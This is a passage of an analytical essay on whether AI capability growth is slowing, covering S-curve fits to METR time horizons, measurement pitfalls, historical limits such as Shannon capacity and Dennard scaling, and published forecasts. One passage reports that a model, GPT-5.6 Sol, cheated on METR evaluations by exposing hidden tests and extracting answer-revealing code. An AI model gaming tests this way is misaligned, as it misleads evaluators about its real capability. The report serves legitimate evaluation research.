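
In *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025. By their estimate, growth had been slowing for eight months when they published the first version in February 2026. The later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed.

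An inflection point implies a ceiling. The most common S-curve, the logistic curve, has the formula

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here y is the time horizon at date t, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start and m is the date of the inflection point. When t equals m, y is L/2, so the ceiling is twice the value at the inflection point. In June 2025 the best models had horizons of about an hour and a half on the tasks METR then used. If the inflection point is in June 2025 and the curve passes near those horizons, the ceiling is about three hours.

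Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. In a January note, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Because that interval includes three hours, the result is not a clear refutation.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was harder to reconcile with the curve. By then METR had revised and enlarged its set of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Interpolating between them puts the best models of June 2025 at about two hours and the curve's ceiling at about four. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and its interval, from 5 to 66 hours, lies entirely above that ceiling.

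Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this fit first in a list of cases where people saw an S-curve too early. Second are official forecasts of solar power, which year after year expected installations to level off while they kept growing. According to the post, every exponential ends, but not necessarily at the moment somebody analyses it. A list of failures can't show how often such forecasts fail, though, and the post also includes a real S-curve. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

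Ge, Bastani and Bastani also have a second model, which these results do not refute. It splits capability into a base part and a reasoning part, gives each its own S-curve and multiplies the two. The base part passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the model projected that the reasoning part would pass its own on 6 June 2026. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. For logistic curves the total is

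growth rate = k₁(1 − B) + k₂(1 − R)

where B and R are the shares of their ceilings that the base and reasoning parts have reached. Suppose k₁ and k₂ are both 100% a year. With both parts at 10% of their ceilings, capability grows at a rate of 180% a year. With the base part at 90% and the reasoning part at 50%, it grows at 60%, and the rate goes on falling towards zero unless somebody adds a third part.

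The plateau is therefore built into the model. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that it assumes progress will level off without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave others to judge whether one is coming. This is the premise about time in the general argument for a wall, and no curve fitted to past horizons can support it.

Their model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, so only later results can distinguish them. METR published new results on 20 November, four and a half months later. Horizons that double every four months would grow 2.2-fold in that time. Even if progress had stopped on 3 July, the gap between the two forecasts would be only slightly larger than METR's usual error, which is about a factor of two in each direction. The real gap is smaller because an S-curve just past its midpoint is still climbing.

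Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge two weaknesses in their comparison of past fit. They tested the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, and a curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always does better on such a test. They also measured error in a way that puts METR's exponential at a disadvantage. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same at four minutes as at five hours. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted their single S-curve to the horizon itself and compared curves by squared error on that scale. A 10% miss at five hours is 30 minutes, or 900 when squared, while a 50% miss at four minutes is 2 minutes, or 4 when squared, so the result depends almost entirely on the latest few models.

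They say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They have a good case on that narrower point.

### Why the two curves look alike for so long

Early on, when y is far below L, the logistic curve almost coincides with the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). Dividing the first by the second gives

1 / (1 + e^(k(t − m))) = 1 − y/L

So when the S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential. The dates in this table assume the exponential doubles every four months.

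| Share of the ceiling reached | S-curve as a share of the exponential | Time from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 13 months before |
| 25% | 75% | 6 months before |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 6 months after |
| 90% | 10% | 13 months after |

The exponential doubles 3.2 times between 10% of the ceiling and the midpoint, which takes about 13 months. Throughout that period, the two curves differ by at most a factor of two, so a single METR measurement isn't enough to distinguish them reliably. Six months after the midpoint, the gap is fourfold, and an analyst should notice it.

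METR's errors are partly shared because every model attempts the same tasks, so comparisons between real models would be somewhat more precise than the individual figures, an advantage this example leaves out. But the example also assumes that the true exponential is known in advance. Real analysts would have to fit it to the data, and as growth slowed they would fit a slower exponential, which would follow the S-curve for longer.

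Epidemiologists had the same difficulty in 2020. In "The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast", Mario Castro and colleagues fitted a model of contagion and confinement to Spanish data from the first wave of Covid-19. Many combinations of parameters matched the growth so far but gave very different dates for the peak, so the team could offer only probabilities. Epidemiologists at least know that an epidemic will stop growing as it runs out of people to infect, and a census can count those people. Apart from resources such as chips and text, nobody can yet count what AI progress might run out of.

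Forecasters who expect growth misjudge the curve too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member revisits their own predictions for 2026, made on 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Written only a month later, the post calls the software engineering forecasts much too conservative. Ge, Bastani and Bastani published their S-curve that same month. However, much of the excitement came from Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours, which has an interval of 5 to 66 hours and so can't settle much about the shape of the curve. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could have been a statistical artefact.

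### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI used a stricter method in the April 2026 study that found faster progress on three of four measures. It fitted each candidate curve to the early part of the data, predicted what came next, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Extra parameters don't automatically improve a curve's ranking, because the curve is tested on results that weren't used to fit it.

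In the top-ranked fit, a pair of straight lines, reasoning models start higher and improve two to three times as fast as other models. The fit uses the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The ranking mostly held under four different ways of choosing which models to include.

But none of the eight candidates was an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. They ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, and the researchers constrained several of the formulas so that they could only speed up. One candidate, a line with a single bend placed where it best fit the data, could have shown a slowdown. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but much weaker evidence against a coming plateau.

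Epoch also reports that several of the accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines, so the data do not determine a precise growth rate. A fairer test would add S-curves to Epoch's candidates, score all of them on the same scale and judge them only on later models. Even then, a six-month forecast may not distinguish a plateau in 2028 from steady growth.

### What the vertical axis does

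Lee's readers see a line that curves sharply upwards on METR's chart if the axis shows hours, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a nearly straight line. Both may show the same trend on different scales. METR's formula for a model's chance of completing a task depends on ln(h) − ln(t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's length. Epoch's formula has the same form, with the model's capability C in place of ln(h) and the benchmark's difficulty d in place of ln(t). If C rises by a fixed amount each year and ln(h) rises in step with it, h grows by a fixed factor each year.

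The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks large or small depending on the unit. It added about seven hours, more than all previous progress put together, but that was about 1.3 doublings. By Epoch's rule of thumb of five points per doubling, this is between six and seven points on the index, or less than half a year of progress at the recent rate. We can't tell from the axis which description is right, and "exponential" partly describes how long people take over hard tasks.

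An inflection point also depends on the axis. A logistic curve plotted in hours has one at half its ceiling, but the curve's logarithm flattens throughout and has none. Percentage scores can instead create an inflection point. Under Epoch's formula, a model family whose capability rises at a steady rate will trace an S-curve on any one benchmark, with the inflection point at 50%. The slowdown above 50% reflects that benchmark's remaining difficulty, so it isn't evidence that the models are improving more slowly.

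A wall in the strict sense, meaning a complete stop in progress, would be easier to recognise than a slowdown. If no new model outperforms the last one, the line is flat whether the scale is hours, logarithms, index points or percentages, provided that the test still includes harder tasks. The size of a slowdown, and even whether there is one, can depend on the scale.

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of each of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then fitted a flexible curve to the data to convert human time to difficulty.

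The result is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 30-minute task in METR's collection is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. The corrected curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's method did. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

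Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into time, the rescaled estimates almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. So METR's trend may be a sound measure of ability at such tasks, even if a 12-hour horizon does not literally mean that a model can do 12-hour tasks.

Their finding matters more for the future of the chart, because nobody knows whether the conversion stays straight for tasks longer than a day or so. If difficulty rises steeply with length there, horizons will flatten while models keep improving as fast as before. If difficulty levels off again, a small improvement will look like a leap. A researcher could distinguish these cases from a real plateau by estimating the difficulty of the new tasks separately, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old ones.

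### What can flatten a curve without a wall

The simplest cause is a test that has run out of hard tasks. METR's revised collection contains about 230, none longer than 30 hours, and only five take 16 hours or more. With five tasks, one more success moves the score on them by 20 percentage points. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) found that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty, but other choices mattered too:

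| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Oddly, Opus 4.6 would have a shorter horizon if it hadn't occasionally failed very easy tasks. METR's formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which also stays high for long tasks. Without them, the curve would be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The longest tasks are also probably a bit shorter than METR's estimates, and correcting this might lower the best horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

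Scores on a saturated exam flatten just below 100%. When a model solves nearly all of METR's tasks, however, its time horizon estimate has an enormous margin of error or is only a lower bound, such as the "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. That was the last point METR added to the original chart, in May 2026. A chart that stops gaining points is not evidence of a plateau or of continued growth.

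Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the tasks are exhausted only at the 50% success level and leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right, since Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. But the higher standard gives less independent information than it seems to, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from one curve with two parameters. As a result, extra successes on hard tasks can even lower the 80% figure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

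METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. That counts against a plateau in work a computer can check, though the lengths of many of the new tasks are estimates.

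Developers can also flatten the curve by pausing training or delaying releases. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. A two-week delay is too short to see, because it would leave horizons only about 8% below a trend that doubles every four months. If every leading company stopped for six months, horizons would end up at about a third of the trend level. On a chart, this would look the same as the start of a wall until the companies resumed.

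Restricted access has a similar effect. The US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5 in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If testers can't use the best model, or can't publish what they find, the public capability curve shows the second-best model instead. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was about 1.7-fold without the latest internal models and 1.9-fold with them.

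A shortage of chips would slow the curve for longer than a pause would. It would also be easier to identify, because estimates of training computation would show slower growth, whereas in a stall that growth would continue. The same check works for pauses, since a company that isn't training large models isn't putting more resources into them. None of this is possible if companies keep both their computation and their best models secret.

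### What can hide a wall

Spending can keep a capability curve rising after the underlying methods have stopped improving. METR's horizon is based on how long people take to do a task and doesn't include the cost of running the model. If developers could make progress only by letting models work longer, and each tenfold increase in computation per task doubled the horizon, a tenfold increase every four months would make METR's chart look the same as it does now. This could not last, because after a year a task that had cost $1 would cost $1,000. To avoid hiding a plateau in this way, testers can publish results at a fixed budget as well as the best result at any price.

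Training aimed at the test can have the same effect at less expense. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, so METR thinks it is hard to write such tasks without overstating how well models do real work. To avoid the problem, its staff would have to write more realistic tasks than the AI companies do.

Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when the public tasks were removed, but this is probably due more to the small number of tasks than to cheating. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks, an area where the model had improved greatly on its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found the high scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar tasks elsewhere.

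In a June evaluation, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same software. One of Sol's submissions contained code that revealed a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder reports that Sol's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated such attempts. This 24-fold range equals about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers neither figure reliable and did not think Sol was far ahead of other models. An evaluator who missed such cheating could report a large gain for a model that had barely improved.

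METR now relies less on a single number. Its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, for which it had ten working days of access, used five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). Such an assessment can be more informative about one model, but it is a poor basis for a trend line, which requires many models to have attempted the same tasks.

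A plateau in one kind of work may also not appear on a chart that tracks another. In visual computer tasks, such as clicking through an unfamiliar program, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. METR's main chart would not show a plateau in these visual tasks.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that a similar gap separates the charts from ordinary work at AI companies. Between June and October 2026, he says, the length of research tasks inside OpenAI that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implies, so the gap is widening.

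Naam's comparison is a useful check because nobody designed those tasks to suit a test. But the tasks change as the models do. Staff who find that a model can write a short program may start giving it vaguer and more awkward problems of the same length. The measured horizon would then grow slowly even if the models were improving quickly. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to keep a fixed sample of old tasks and give it to each new model.

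METR's new tasks that require judgement are a step towards measuring such work. In one, models design tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. Even so, Opus 5.5 and other recent models are what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

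Performance on these tasks is low, but on test design it has not been flat. Two grades a year apart can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because each result depends on experts who have to read the work and may disagree about it. Models could stop getting better at judgement for a year or more before anyone could demonstrate it, even while their time horizons on checkable tasks kept doubling.

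## What would a demonstrated limit look like?

A demonstrated limit is a barrier that someone has stated precisely and shown to apply to every method in a named class, either by proof or by repeated failed attempts to get past it. Researchers in other fields, including communications, computer science and chip-making, have sometimes managed to tell such a limit from a lack of progress.

### Shannon's channel capacity

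In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a formula for the most information that a noisy channel can carry. For a channel with steady random noise it is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies the channel passes, in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's. A telephone line that passes 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second.

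Engineers protect messages with codes, which add extra bits so that the receiver can correct errors. Shannon proved that some code can make the chance of error as small as one likes at any transmission rate below the channel's capacity, C, but that no code can do this at a rate above C.

The proof gave engineers a target but no practical way to reach it. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes, which came within 0.7 decibels of the limit. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code of a different design that came within 0.04 decibels, so it needed only about 1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. Shannon's limit is therefore close to what the best engineering can achieve, whereas the hallucination theorem of Xu and colleagues is compatible with almost any error rate in practice.

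By the mid-1990s, telephone modems ran at 33,600 bits per second, close to the capacity of a good line. Broadband then sent millions of bits per second down the same copper wires by using frequencies far above those of the human voice. This was consistent with the theorem because the wider range of frequencies made B much larger.

### The sorting bound

A similar result covers programs that sort a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of n different items can be in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A program that sorts every list therefore needs

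k ≥ log₂(n!)

Sorting a list by comparing pairs of items has a proven limit. Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so sorting some lists takes three comparisons. By the same argument, sorting a million items takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from 1945, never needs more than 19 million.

The proof covers every program that learns the order only through comparisons, including programs nobody has written yet. Sceptics of language models would need a theorem of this kind to establish a paradigm ceiling. But the proof doesn't cover methods that use the values being sorted. A teacher with a million exam marks between 0 and 100, for example, can count how many pupils got each mark and then write the marks out in order, without comparing any two.

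### Barriers in complexity theory

Complexity theorists have proved limits on their own methods of proof. Their most famous open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered programs with an oracle, an imaginary device that solves one kind of problem in a single step. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. Most proof techniques known at the time "relativize", which means they work just as well if every program has the same oracle. Such techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP, because a proof of either answer would also have to hold with both oracles, and it would be false with one of them.

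Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier in 1994. To show that a problem needs large circuits, researchers usually looked for a property that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if the property is also common among random functions and quick to check. Checking for the property would then distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which would break the pseudorandom functions that cryptographers rely on. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs large circuits, and showing this was a leading strategy for proving that P and NP differ.

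These results rule out whole families of arguments, so theorists looked for other techniques. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved a new lower bound for a restricted type of circuit, using a method that avoids both barriers.

An AI sceptic could copy the logic of the oracle proof by finding two situations that look identical to every system in some class but require different actions. Any system in that class would get at least one of them wrong. Brcic and Yampolskiy classify such theorems under indistinguishability, where no amount of data helps because different causes produce exactly the same data.

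One limit of this kind is easy to prove. Suppose a language model reads only the last million tokens and has no other memory. If two conversations differ only before that point, the model must respond to them in the same way, even if one contains an earlier promise that calls for a different answer. More parameters or training would not change this. Developers get around the limit by letting the model keep notes, which give it another form of memory, so the proof no longer applies.

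### How chips stopped getting faster

Limits in engineering rest on physics and experience as well as mathematics. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when designers shrink a transistor and its voltage in proportion. The power it uses for switching is

P = c × V² × f

where c is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Suppose every dimension shrinks by 30%. Then c and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values and f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. Power per transistor falls to 0.49 of what it was, but so does the area. The chip therefore has twice as many transistors, each running about 40% faster, and gets no hotter.

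This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2005. A transistor is a switch that turns on at a threshold voltage. To keep lowering V without losing speed, designers also had to lower the threshold, but a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises this leakage tenfold. Designers had to stop lowering V at around one volt, and from then on higher speeds meant hotter chips.

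Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, warned in 2001 that if trends continued, processors would reach the power density of a nuclear reactor by 2005. Intel had a strong incentive to solve this problem, because it sold its chips largely on their speed, but in October 2004 it cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. The clock speed of its fastest desktop processors had risen 38-fold in the decade to 2004, from 100 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. Over the next twenty years it rose only 1.6-fold, to a peak of 6.2 gigahertz.

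Clock speed hit a wall in the strict sense, but computing as a whole did not. From 2005, manufacturers put two or more processors on each chip. Graphics chips went further, with thousands of simple processors working in parallel, and researchers used them to train the networks behind modern AI.

### Moore's law

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, was much harder to declare over. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965 and in 1975 put the interval at about two years.

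People have often predicted the end of Moore's law. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that transistors could not work with channels shorter than about a quarter of a micrometre. They gave both a minimum size and a mechanism, electrical breakdown in the materials, but manufacturers passed that size in the late 1990s by using lower voltages and controlling the impurities in the silicon better. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel wrote in *Science* that several problems with smaller transistors had no known solutions. He was right at the time, but by 2007 Intel was selling chips with a new insulating material.

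Moore's law has slowed considerably, but no single date marks its end. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its successor two years later has 208 billion, but on two joined pieces. Each piece holds 104 billion, 30% more than the H100, whereas Moore's law predicts a doubling. One product line is a small sample, but the cost of each new generation of factories has also risen steeply.

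### What the established limits have in common

These cases suggest seven criteria for a demonstrated limit.

1. A precise task and resource. Shannon's theorem is about bits per second for a given bandwidth and power. "Real understanding" is too vague for this purpose. Guerzhoy could find the flaw in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues because they had written their claim formally, and he warns that too much nuance can make a theory impossible to refute.
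2. A number. Without one, nobody can tell whether a system is close to its limit or far below it.
3. A named class of methods, such as sorting by comparison, so that everyone knows what would count as an escape.
4. Checked premises. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy record whether each is proven and on what assumptions. They mark the uncontrollability of AI, for example, as proven without full rigour and "under degenerate conditions".
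5. A mechanism, such as leakage current. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini recalls that he once compared AI methods to ever taller towers, which will never reach the moon. He gave up the argument because actual physical laws limit what a tower can do.
6. A prediction made in advance, like Gelsinger's.
7. Failure by independent groups with strong incentives to succeed. Intel's competitors couldn't sell much faster clock speeds either, although any of them would have profited enormously from doing so.

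A theorem needs to meet only the first four requirements, but a limit based on experience must also meet the last three, because the Hoeneisen and Mead case shows that a number with a plausible mechanism can still be wrong.

### Signs to look for in AI

Each of the four claims about a wall would require different evidence. Any exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but reasonable ones can be based on known growth rates and measurement errors.

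| Claim | Sign and threshold | Rival explanations to exclude | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted method | The computation needed to match a fixed older model falls by less than a fifth a year at three or more laboratories | Secret improvements, too little computing power for experiments, researchers leaving for other methods | About two years |
| Exhausted inputs | The computation behind the largest training runs less than doubles in two years while chips or electricity become dearer | Deliberate pauses, secrecy, weak demand | About two years |
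| Paradigm ceiling | The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than three points while training computation grows tenfold | Saturated tests, withheld models, poor training data | 17 months to two and a half years |
| Machine ceiling | A proof covers a task that people can do, or several unrelated paradigms stop at the same predicted score below human level | Faults shared by the tests, the data or the hardware | Unknown, probably decades without a proof |

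If a method were exhausted, its efficiency would improve much more slowly than Epoch AI's estimates of recent progress. At Epoch's estimate of a threefold gain a year, matching an old model after two years takes a ninth of the original computation. At the bottom of Epoch's range, a twofold gain a year, it takes a quarter. If the required computation fell by less than a fifth a year, matching the model after two years would still take more than 64% of the original amount.

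A limit is hard to demonstrate because laboratories keep their best methods secret. Public contests offer a partial substitute. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100s. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025. If it stopped falling for a long time, that would be easy to see, but it might only mean that the training of small models has little room left to improve.

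If each improvement in AI costs more than the last, that is evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't demonstrate a limit, because an exhausted method would yield no further improvements however much was spent. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

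Prices help to distinguish a shortage of inputs from a loss of interest. Chips become more expensive if developers want more than factories can make, but if investors have given up, chips become cheaper and data centres stand idle. At the recent rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow 25-fold in two years. Outsiders should therefore notice if it less than doubled, even though estimates for single models can be wrong by a factor of two or three.

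### Testing for a paradigm ceiling

The threshold for a paradigm ceiling is based on the index's recent rise of about 12 points with a tenfold increase in effective computation. Each score is uncertain by about three points, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about four, and the absence of a 12-point rise would be clear. Training computation grows tenfold in 17 months if it increases fivefold a year, and in two and a half years if it increases 2.5-fold a year.

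Any such rule should first be tested on past data. "No new record for a year" would have raised a false alarm, because GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023 and rapid progress followed. The condition about computation prevents this, since no known model in that year used ten times as much computation as GPT-4. The later GPT-4.5 probably did, and although it was disappointing, it scored 137.6 against GPT-4's 125.8, a rise of far more than three points.

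The index could also miss a ceiling if models had seen the test questions. Training data may contain reworded copies, which are hard to filter out. At least 7 of the 30 questions in a 2025 mathematics competition, for example, were already on the internet. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts, has a forecasting question about this problem, *Does hidden interpolation explain >25% of AI progress?* (2025). In December 2025 the question's author thought that such copies explained 35% of apparent progress on the index since 2023, and traders gave a 43% chance that his final estimate would exceed 25%. If 35% is right, about nine of the 14 points gained each year are genuine. Testers can reduce the problem by adding questions written after a model's training ended.

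Prediction error would give an earlier warning than the index. Researchers can fit a scaling law to small models and predict the loss of a large one before training it. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. With Hoffmann's constants, a tenfold increase in both parameters and training text should lower the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model from 1.94 to 1.81. If two large models in a row, at different companies, improved by less than half the predicted amount, the law would be failing. Researchers would then have to rule out poor or repeated text and faults in the training run, for instance by retraining the small models on the large models' data.

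Each such test takes only as long as a training run, but outsiders have rarely had the figures, though that may be changing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its pre-training perplexity has improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It equals e^L, so losses of 1.94 and 1.81 correspond to perplexities of about 7.0 and 6.1. To test a scaling law with such a record, outsiders would also need to know each model's size and the data it was trained on.

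Even if loss and the index both stalled, this would be evidence of a ceiling only for the ways of training language models that companies had tried, and someone would still need to explain the stall. Showing a ceiling for machines in general would require the same pattern across paradigms. Turbo codes and the code that Chung and colleagues simulated work differently, but both approach the limit Shannon derived decades earlier. If language models, LeCun's architecture and some third design all stopped at a score that a theory had predicted, that would be strong evidence of a general ceiling. At present there is no such theory, and there is only one paradigm at the frontier.

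### Signposts that people have published

Several forecasters have written down what they expect to see. A signpost is useful only if it would look different depending on who is right. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sensibly describes a slow and a fast path to AGI before looking for signs that distinguish them. On the slow path, reports of a wall are right about simply adding data and parameters, but a new generation of models still appears in 2025 or 2026. Better models in those years are therefore not evidence against the slow path.

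The clearest proposed signs of a limit name a specific task. In 2023 Jessica Taylor considered a prompt that asks for 20 words, with exactly two cases of a word appearing twice in a row and two of a word appearing three times in a row. She expected that by 2025 models might solve it but would probably fail a similar task that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions* she marks this prediction as false and says she underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

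Optimists have made testable forecasts too. Under a heading that predicts no "wall", *AI and Its Consequences* gives an 85% chance that a model will score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. This probably came true, as Stanford HAI had already put the best scores near 100% of the human baseline. But OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A score above 84% may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the tests, so the forecast could come true without settling much.

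Trends can also help show whether progress is reaching a limit. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats that year's growth in time horizons on software tasks as evidence against an S-curve that levelled off shortly after GPT-4. It also says that reinforcement learning had too short a record to give much confidence in continued returns, and that pre-training seemed to be yielding less than it used to.

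### The "Bear Case"

The most detailed pessimistic forecast is *A Bear Case*, which Thane Ruthenis published on the forum LessWrong in March 2025. Ruthenis expects language models to become very useful tools but not AGI. They would keep improving, but with less and less effect on their general intelligence, until someone finds a different approach, probably in the 2030s. Of the four claims, this is the paradigm ceiling, with a new paradigm 5 to 15 years away.

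Some of the predictions are checkable:

- Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, while allowing that it might take years. They were still failing most of the problems then. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated.
- GPT-5 was to be a smaller improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4. On Epoch's index the steps were 12.4 and 11.8 points, too close to call. The prediction was also about a much larger model trained mainly on text, and Ruthenis foresaw that OpenAI might give the name to something else.
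- Reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.

The last of these looks doubtful, at least in mathematics. Ruthenis argued that models seem clever partly because readers supply the good interpretation themselves. A reader can do that with a philosophical essay but not with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because Alpöge took part, this is not a discovery by a model alone, but it is still far from what Ruthenis led readers to expect.

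In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis wrote that if models "solve" mathematics, the consequences are hard to estimate and the essay's other predictions might no longer hold. The essay doesn't define "solve", so its critics and defenders can disagree about whether this has happened.

Other predictions are harder to score. One is that reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check. METR's early results on test design suggest some improvement, but from a very low level. Another is that agents will keep losing their way on long, complicated tasks. METR's time horizons grew enormously after March 2025, but Ruthenis had already objected that its tasks were unrealistically tidy. The failures Kirgis and colleagues found in research agents are better evidence for this prediction.

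In the comments, a reader asked what would change the author's mind. Another complained that the answers, such as models finishing Pokémon at the first attempt or solving programming, already amounted to AGI and so gave no earlier warning. Someone else replied that models might pass some of these tests without being AGI, as happened with chess, but agreed that the remaining tests were close to AGI and that people might not see it coming until the last moment. This is a weakness in the forecast, because a sceptic who accepts only AGI as evidence can't be proved wrong until it arrives.

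Ruthenis also set a date to review the forecast, expecting the probability of rival views to "evaporate by this year's end". In a September 2025 comment on Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Ruthenis called rapid progress indisputable but was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. Ruthenis still put the chance that they would have transformative effects at about 20%, so the rival views had not evaporated by then. The central prediction, that this paradigm will not produce AGI by the 2030s, remains open.

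### Two bets on a wall

In November 2023 Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, asked people how likely it was that by 2026 deep learning would seem to have hit a "non-transient wall" at some point in 2023–2025. This led to two questions on Manifold.

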